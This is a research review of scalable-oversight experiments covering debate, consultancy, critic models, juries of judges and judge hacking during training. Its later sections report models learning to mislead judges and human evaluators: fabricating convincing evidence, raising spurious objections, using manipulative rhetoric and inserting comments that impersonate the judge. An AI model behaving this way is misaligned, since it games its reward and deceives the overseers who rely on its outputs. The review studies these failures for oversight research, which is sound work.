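Hiding the text also makes the results hard to interpret. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls it an artificial barrier, since the judge could have answered many of the questions by reading the story. AI judges sometimes lack material that an adviser has, like the judge that never saw the retrieved passages on building costs. But these experiments mainly show that debate can pass information to a judge. They are weaker evidence of whether a judge can follow a difficult argument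 over material it already has.

### People judging without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They gave the debaters no hidden text. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. Its false counterpart was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. About half of the participants held a mistaken belief of this kind about their topic.

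Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was .028 after adjustment for the number of comparisons. In consultancy, where one copy argued for an assigned statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

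The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so even people who guessed the second time would have improved. Carro and colleagues had two more groups read debates before discussing them with others. After reading, one group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after adjustment. Together with the first group's 16 points, the gains average about ten points. Debate probably does help people, but 16 points is likely an overestimate.

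After a debate, people were right more often when they were confident. They were correct in 61.3% of all judgments, but in 74.0% of those where they rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and check the others further.

Another group answered a question on a different statement about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the debated statement before the debate, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer to related questions. But the adjusted p-value is 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

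They also note that this group ended up about as accurate as the one that answered on the debated statement itself. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so most of the benefit may have disappeared. Transfer may occur, but the experiment gives very little evidence of it.

### Do models benefit less than people?

The table compares people to models that had no instructions about what to believe. The fourth column shows how the number of wrong answers changed.

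| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% | below .01 |

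The title's contrast between people and models is too strong. Every model in the table was more accurate before reading a debate than people were afterwards. GPT-5.2 was wrong only 15% of the time before debate, so it could not have gained 16 points. Debate also removed a larger share of its errors than of people's. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, which left little room for improvement.

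Debate seems to have made some models less accurate. Gemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's decline in debate could be chance, but its accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helped model judges on code and logic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

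One possible explanation is that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn much from them, and Gemma too weak to follow them. Human judges don't fit this explanation well, because they still benefited even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. Carro and colleagues present the explanation only tentatively, because they didn't vary the gap directly.

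Model judges were also instructed to hold a true or a false view of each topic, for a fairer comparison with people who hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant and roughly as large as the average gain for people. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed.

Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy also hardly changed, but the effect depended on whether the belief it had been told to hold was true. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one.

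A single consultant could talk Claude Sonnet 4 out of both true and false beliefs. A debate always included an argument for the belief the judge had been given, and Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more likely to keep that belief but no better at telling whether it was true. However, the instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise a good argument.

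### Rhetoric in a debate

Even a judge with no prior opinion may respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the original story had suspected. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones.

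In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's later turns in a manipulative style. The new version was longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies, or was written to anchor the reader to an early piece of information. Each of 369 people then read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

On average, the styling moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, compared with an unstyled debate (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the styling from one side to the other therefore changes a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so the study can't show which styles worked.

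Liu and colleagues selected debates that could sway a judge. They showed each styled version to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the styled side and none moved away. They regenerated the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected to be persuasive, and are a poor guide to the effect of a typical long or jargon-filled argument. The result is still relevant to training, because a debater trained to win would also search for rhetoric that sways the judge.

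The researchers also left the opponent's turns unchanged when they rewrote the styled side, so the opponent couldn't point out an added fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. Since debate is supposed to work through such replies, the study may overstate how well these styles would do against an opponent that could react.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and there were only two stories per order, too few to separate the effect of order from differences between the stories.

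About 30% of participants identified which side had used a biased style, and they sided with it less often than other participants did (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the style may have protected them. However, they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so rejecting an argument may also have made them more likely to call it biased. Of those who explained their verdict, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the rest were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges towards such evidence would help.

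### When a debater can choose the judge's mistake

A debater can exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time. Suppose the judge in the prime-number debate is more than 99% accurate on the numbers up to 128, and its only error is believing that 91 is prime. Alice can claim there are 32 primes instead of 31, count 91 as the extra one, and let Bob trace their disagreement to that number. The judge will then rule for Alice even though Bob made no mistake.

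According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. As in training, whether anyone can exploit an error therefore matters more than how often it occurs.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* analyses one possible defence: letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of all possible questions. If Bob could overrule the judge on one number in 128, he would choose 91 and defeat Alice's lie. An honest Alice who claimed exactly 31 primes would also lose, because Bob could overrule the judge on some other number. She could win by claiming that there are between 30 and 32, since a single error can't make that false. In general, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim wins only if some argument for it would survive the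 permitted share of errors. The outcome is less clear when their computing power is limited.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries as another defence, because a false claim that fools one judge may not fool a different one.

### What juries added

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes conditions under which a group decides better than one person. For example, three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time are right about 65% of the time by majority vote. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. So even when judges' errors are independent, voting makes a group more reliable only if its members are usually right.

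Carro and colleagues combined their human participants' verdicts into group votes. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of majority votes from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any procedure using human judges. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added only about one percentage point and confidence weighting about four.

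Discussion did not help people much either. Groups that talked after reading the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed it with two language models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

In the experiments with models, the researchers mostly used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some to hold a true belief and the others a false one. Debate followed by voting brought no significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies had to reach agreement, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief.

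The copies often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges with a true belief gave it up somewhat more often than those with a false one. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may therefore be more persuasive than right ones, which would challenge the premise of debate. Their evidence does not establish this, because the difference was not significant after they controlled for the judges' confidence (p = .22).

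Panels of seven judges that mixed five models did better, improving from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy during discussion. However, their judges had been right 61.3% of the time before reading the debate, so debate and discussion together added only about three points. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the models or the personas. Carro and colleagues also didn't test simple voting with mixed panels.

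The results for copies are what we would expect if the judges' errors were highly correlated. *SLMJury* (2026) found much the same when small models checked whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, at a third of the cost. No group of judges that discussed their answers did better than its strongest member. None of these experiments directly tests the protection that Voudouris, Witte and Akata have in mind, because no debater searched for claims that would fool the jury.

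### What an opponent adds and what it leaves to the judge

An opponent is most useful when a consultant misleads the judge by leaving out facts, because an opponent who knows those facts has an incentive to supply them. In the consultancies that Khan and colleagues examined, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, and some accepted a wrong answer without any plausible evidence. In debates, most wrong verdicts occurred because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

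This benefit depends on whether the opponent detects what the first model left out or got wrong. Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model, which probably miss many of the same errors and omissions. An opponent's failure to refute a claim is good evidence for the claim only if the opponent would have been likely to find a flaw if there were one. In the obfuscated arguments problem, an extreme case, the opponent can detect that a flaw exists and still be unable to find it.

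When the opponent does find the flaw, the judge still has to recognise that it is real. Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

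Another 12 wrong verdicts concerned questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them to suit its answer. In two more cases, it drew the judge's attention to only part of the question. An opponent can object to these tactics, but the judge has to decide what the question means.

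## Critique experiments: judges helped by a single critic

Researchers gave model-written critiques to people first and to model judges later. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to find flaws in summaries that answer a question about a text. In one example, the question is where a story is set, and the summary's answer is a medieval kingdom. The model's critique is that the kingdom is in a video game, Minecraft.

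Saunders and colleagues asked paid evaluators to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Evaluators who also saw up to eight critiques from a model listed about 50% more flaws. Those evaluators might have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the evaluators' criticisms valid when they had help, and 73% when they didn't.

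The critiques therefore made people more thorough without making them much less accurate. But people with help made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognise a flawed summary without being able to say what is wrong with it, so a critic's verdict can be better than the reasons it gives. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

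Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques of computer programs. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of critiques. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid programmers, even though the programmers could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They had a median of five years' experience with Python.

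However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Versions that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they flagged problems. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer invented ones.

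McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, raters who read its critique found a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater found a serious problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look slightly better than it is, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have influenced the raters.

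### One critique for a weaker judge

The people in these studies could often recognise a bad suggestion and discard it. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can do the same. As in the contest problem, one strong model wrote both the answers (as the proposer) and the critiques (as the critic), and a weaker model judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ benchmark and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge sees the whole problem, so a critique can't help by quoting text the judge lacks.

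Elasky and colleagues measured judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by passing everything. For right answers, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

where a is the number of right answers the judge passes, b is the number of wrong answers it passes, and c is the number of right answers it rejects. The score for wrong answers swaps the roles of right and wrong, and of passing and rejecting. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

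Gains in macro-F1 can be much larger than gains in accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are right. A judge that passes all 100 has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because its F1 score on wrong programs is 0. If it caught 12 of the 20 wrong programs and wrongly rejected four right ones, its accuracy would be 88% and its macro-F1 0.80.

Debate with a critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five model pairings. One of those gains shrank to 7 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairings showed no measurable gain, and based on the confidence intervals, a gain of more than about four points is unlikely.

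To isolate the effect of one critique, the table compares the judge's error rate when it sees only the proposed answer with its error rate when it also sees the critic's opening statement. The critic's own error rate is the share of answers on which it wrongly agreed or disagreed with the proposer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Errors, judge alone | Errors, critic | Errors, judge with critique | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
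|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 22% | 11% | 11% | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 24% | 9% | 9% | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 37% | 22% | 20% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | 17% | 20% | 18% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | 25% | 24% | 23% | +2.3 |

In the top row, the critique helped the judge reject more wrong programs without rejecting more right ones. Alone, Qwen3.5-35B passed about 94% of right programs and 65% of wrong ones. With a critique, it passed about 95% and 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 instead rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. A critique raised the share of right answers it passed by 33 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 8.5. Much of the benefit for Opus came from a competent critic agreeing with the proposer.

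Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals also cut the estimated cost per program from about six cents to two in the larger Qwen pairing. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

More text or computation doesn't explain the gain either. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that defended its own answer, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing did not improve significantly, and the judge in the smaller pairing got worse.

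### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

The table fits the condition about the critic's ability. In the three pairings that gained, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge did alone, while in the other two it was only slightly better or was worse. The strong model was better at checking answers than at finding them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough by itself.

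In principle, though, a critic no better than the judge could help. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 answers and their errors are independent. They agree on 68 answers and are right on 64 of those. If the judge correctly settles three-quarters of the 32 disagreements by checking, it is right on 88 answers in total. The judges in the bottom two rows got little or none of this benefit, either because their errors overlapped with the critic's or because they didn't check.

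Some evidence suggests that gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B didn't check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and label whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. In the three pairings that gained from a critic, judges did such work in 78–100% of their correct verdicts, with or without the critic. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

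In the prompt for programs, the judges had instructions not to simply trust either model and to trace the code on at least one example before giving a verdict. The weaker judges may have treated this checking as already done because a critic was present.

One puzzle shows how checking a critic's reasoning can help even when its conclusion is wrong. The proposed answer was a large grid that contained the smaller input grid twice. The critic considered objecting to the repetition, but dropped the idea and agreed with the proposer. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, checked the abandoned objection against the worked examples. The input appeared exactly once in each, so the judge correctly ruled against both models. It had accepted the answer when it heard only the proposer's defence, and would have done so again if it had merely summarised the critic's conclusion.

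### A failure that Elasky and colleagues misdescribe

Elasky and colleagues use the contest problem about blocking points as their main example of a judge that failed to check. They say the judge made up the program's special rule for n = 0, but the program in their full transcript does have this rule. It prints 1 and stops if n is 0. The critic's objection about n = 0 was therefore false, and the judge was right to reject it.

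The program was still wrong, for a different reason. When n is 4, for example, it prints 16 instead of 20. The proposer had defended a formula based on powers of two, and the critic accepted that formula while attacking code that the proposer hadn't submitted. The judge tested the program with n = 10, got 64, and recorded 64 as the expected answer, but the right answer is 56. The judge had apparently taken its expected answer from the formula it was supposed to check.

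The judge also credited the formula to "the geometric analysis in the problem statement". That analysis appears only in the proposer's speech, so the judge had lost track of where the claim came from. The example is still a failure of vigilance, but the judge's mistake was to accept a claim that both models shared. The judge's table of test cases looked like an independent check, but it wasn't one for inputs beyond the published examples.

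The verification rates are open to some doubt. A single model labelled the transcripts, no person has checked a sample of its labels, and the paper's interpretation of one of its own example transcripts is wrong. Each rate is also based on only 51 to 89 verdicts. A fall from about 80% to 16% is too large to be sampling error, but it can be hard to tell from what a judge wrote whether it really checked something.

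### Does the judge add anything to the critic?

In the three pairings that improved, judges that saw a critique scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. This is useful if the critic is reliable, but it is unclear what the judge contributed. In the larger Qwen pairing, a developer could have used the critic's verdict alone and had about the same number of errors.

A judge and its critic can have similar totals without being wrong about the same answers, as happened in the puzzle with the repeated grid. But if these judges had done much independent checking, they should have done noticeably better than their critics. A judge that mostly adopts its critic's verdicts will repeat its errors, which in these experiments were mostly missed flaws. Critics raised false objections to correct answers in only 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programs.

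This experiment gives little evidence about how the judges would respond to an adversarial critic, which could choose its errors. The instructions for programs described a collaborative review, in which the critic could win by agreeing with a right answer and would lose by objecting to it. It may be sensible for a judge to follow such a critic closely.

The evidence for the two conditions is also thin. There were only five pairings, and the two without a gain met neither condition. So the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether a judge that doesn't check would benefit from an excellent one. General ability might explain the whole pattern, since Elasky and colleagues describe the three pairings that gained as the most capable.

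When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model they already used as the critic, the judge's unaided macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its score with a critique stayed at 0.85. The gain from full debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3. Using a better judge therefore helped almost as much as adding a critic. Developers who use a small judge to save money could switch to a better one, but those whose judge is already their strongest trusted model could not.

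The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct their own tests. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the smaller Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by more than eight points without a critic and hardly changed with one. The instructions seem to have encouraged this judge to invent failures in correct programs, which made the critic look more valuable than it was. Removing them from gpt-oss-20B's prompt lowered its scores, partly because it then returned more verdicts in an unreadable format.

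### Who decides whether a critique helped?

Measuring a critique's benefit requires knowing which answers were right. Chang and Geng (2026) show in *RAudit* how much this can matter. They gave models critiques of their own answers and let them revise. The net effect of a critique is the number of wrong answers it corrected minus the number of right answers it led the model to abandon.

When GPT-4o judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to questions about cause and effect, the net effect of the critiques was +30. When GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, the net effect was −11, and the measured share of right answers that Claude abandoned rose from 17% to 33%. The stronger judge is more likely to be correct, but the disagreement alone doesn't prove it. Two experimenters who each used only one of these judges could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the critiques helped.

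Chang and Geng also compared polite critiques with forceful ones. On the causal questions, forceful critiques led GPT-3.5 to abandon 14.8 percentage points more of its right answers than polite ones did, but not to correct more of its wrong ones. On arithmetic problems in which a user had suggested a wrong answer, forceful critiques worked better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 95.4% before any critique, 94.4% after polite ones and 98.0% after forceful ones.

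The arithmetic result may have more to do with the critiques' content than with their tone. In one printed example, the polite critic misleadingly suggests that the user's wrong figure, $11,403, might mean that the model had missed a setup fee. Claude then invents such a fee and abandons its correct answer of $9,500. In another example, the forceful critic points out that a model calculated 45 but answered 50, a real inconsistency that the model could check.

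Hidden tests avoid the problem of choosing a judge, but they can be wrong too, like the BigCodeBench test that required three files with the same name. In earlier experiments on that benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found that judges passed 90% of supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They traced the increase to faults in the benchmark. One task described a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both models' programs returned ten, the judge correctly accepted them, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so Elasky and colleagues left the original benchmark out of their main experiments.

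### Research proposals, where there is no test to run

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

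Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate often combines scores from different people, because few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, they agreed 83% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points because there were so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

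Some of the errors were systematic. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and models were told not to focus on how well it did so, but they often did anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A critic that also focused on how well proposals answered their questions would confirm the judge's mistakes.

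The models had no critic, but the researchers' discussions give some idea of what criticism can do for such judgments. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and selection for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after across all confidence levels. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but only 65 comparisons were in that group after discussion.

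Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work. A critique could easily fix a misreading, because the judge can just reread the text, but there may be nothing to check when the dispute is about whether a technique would work. The discussions may also have been too short to resolve much. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculates that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objects that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion.

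Models also do poorly at choosing a direction during a long task. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 recent models averaged about 51% on research decisions. They averaged 58% and 36% on two kinds of engineering decision, so research was harder than only one of them.

Telling a judge to be tougher is a poor substitute for improving its judgment, because it can also make the judge reject sound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B's assessments of research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, the model recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

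Its macro-F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.59, but it may not have become any better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. Signal detection theory predicts that a judge with the second set of results, if made lenient enough to reject only 1% of sound proposals, would catch about 6% of weak ones, which is close to the first set. The aggressive prompt may therefore have changed only the judge's threshold for rejecting proposals. By comparison, the critiques of programs more than halved the share of wrong programs that Qwen3.5-35B passed, without making it reject more correct ones.

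Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test on a small labelled sample whether a critic beats the judge before relying on the critic. This is straightforward for programs, but labels for research proposals would have to come from experts who often disagree, and a sample the size of TASTE would be too small to reliably detect a critic that was five points better than its judge.

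## What happens when advisers are trained to convince the judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics on the judge's verdicts. A critic trained this way learns to write whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a critic's reward is the share of eight judge votes that go against the author, and the author's solution is correct. If the critic says the solution is correct, all eight votes favour the author and the critic's reward is zero. If it objects that the problem didn't specify real rather than complex numbers, one vote may go against the author, for a reward of 0.125. Reinforcement learning then makes the objection more common, without any intent to deceive on the critic's part. Kenton and colleagues saw their critics learn to raise such ambiguities, even though this rarely won a majority of the votes.

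### Measuring judge hacking

Authors can hack a judge in the same way, by learning to write wrong solutions that it accepts. The usual sign is that rewards rise while the judge's verdicts become less closely related to the truth. Kenton and colleagues measure that relation with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge passes, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has about 0.

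Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge passes 54 of them along with 12 wrong ones, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.62. Later it passes 58 right solutions and 34 wrong ones. The pass rate has risen from 66% to 92% although the solutions are no better, and the MCC has fallen to 0.21. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can reveal hacking by either side.

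*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share it got right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate didn't become inflated.

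The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. One panel passed an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it. It passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. But Zhou had kept the model's accuracy low by not letting it reason before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and its pass rate was only nine percentage points away from its accuracy.

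Creative writing has no answer key, so researchers may use a stronger judge instead, but training can produce outputs that fool that judge too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, taught small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120B and then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning, the rewards they gave rose while gpt-oss-120B's scores eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned, gpt-oss-120B gave high scores to the models they trained, but those models had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4.1 as well. One small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons this way. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on a fixed test, so the results did little to predict how they would perform in training.

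### Models trained for human approval

The judge being convinced can also be a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train a language model to score well with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affected human evaluators, who had three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a program.

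Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model never received the story, and the model in training was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched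 to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of hacking.

They reran only one version of the story task and did not repeat the tests on people. The missing text can't fully explain the original result, because the newer model showed no hacking even with the shortened stories. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that shortening text is common in training and that real evaluators don't have time to read long sources.

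The evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, and Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, because the model had little opportunity to earn its reward honestly.

### Training an author against a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could reduce judge hacking by an author during training. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge, which stayed frozen throughout, could solve about 66% of them by itself. The author started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

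When the judge saw only the solution, the author's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. With a critic, which trained alongside the author as the same model in a different role, it peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers, which shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve, gave 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

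The percentage is less certain than it looks, because Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers only once. The critic would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. A developer without correct answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. However, training with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the author, so some of the stability may have come from slower training.

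Without a critic, the author learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. This exploits language models' difficulty in telling who wrote which part of a text. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge hadn't changed. With a critic, the author did not develop the same habits, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

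Hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, performance on new problems fell much more for advisers trained on correct answers than for those trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

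### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test whether a weaker judge would benefit more from debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC held up best when the author could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced an author almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

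The arguments themselves were less encouraging. The weakened judge's critics often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. The author's rebuttals used bold type, capitals and accusations.

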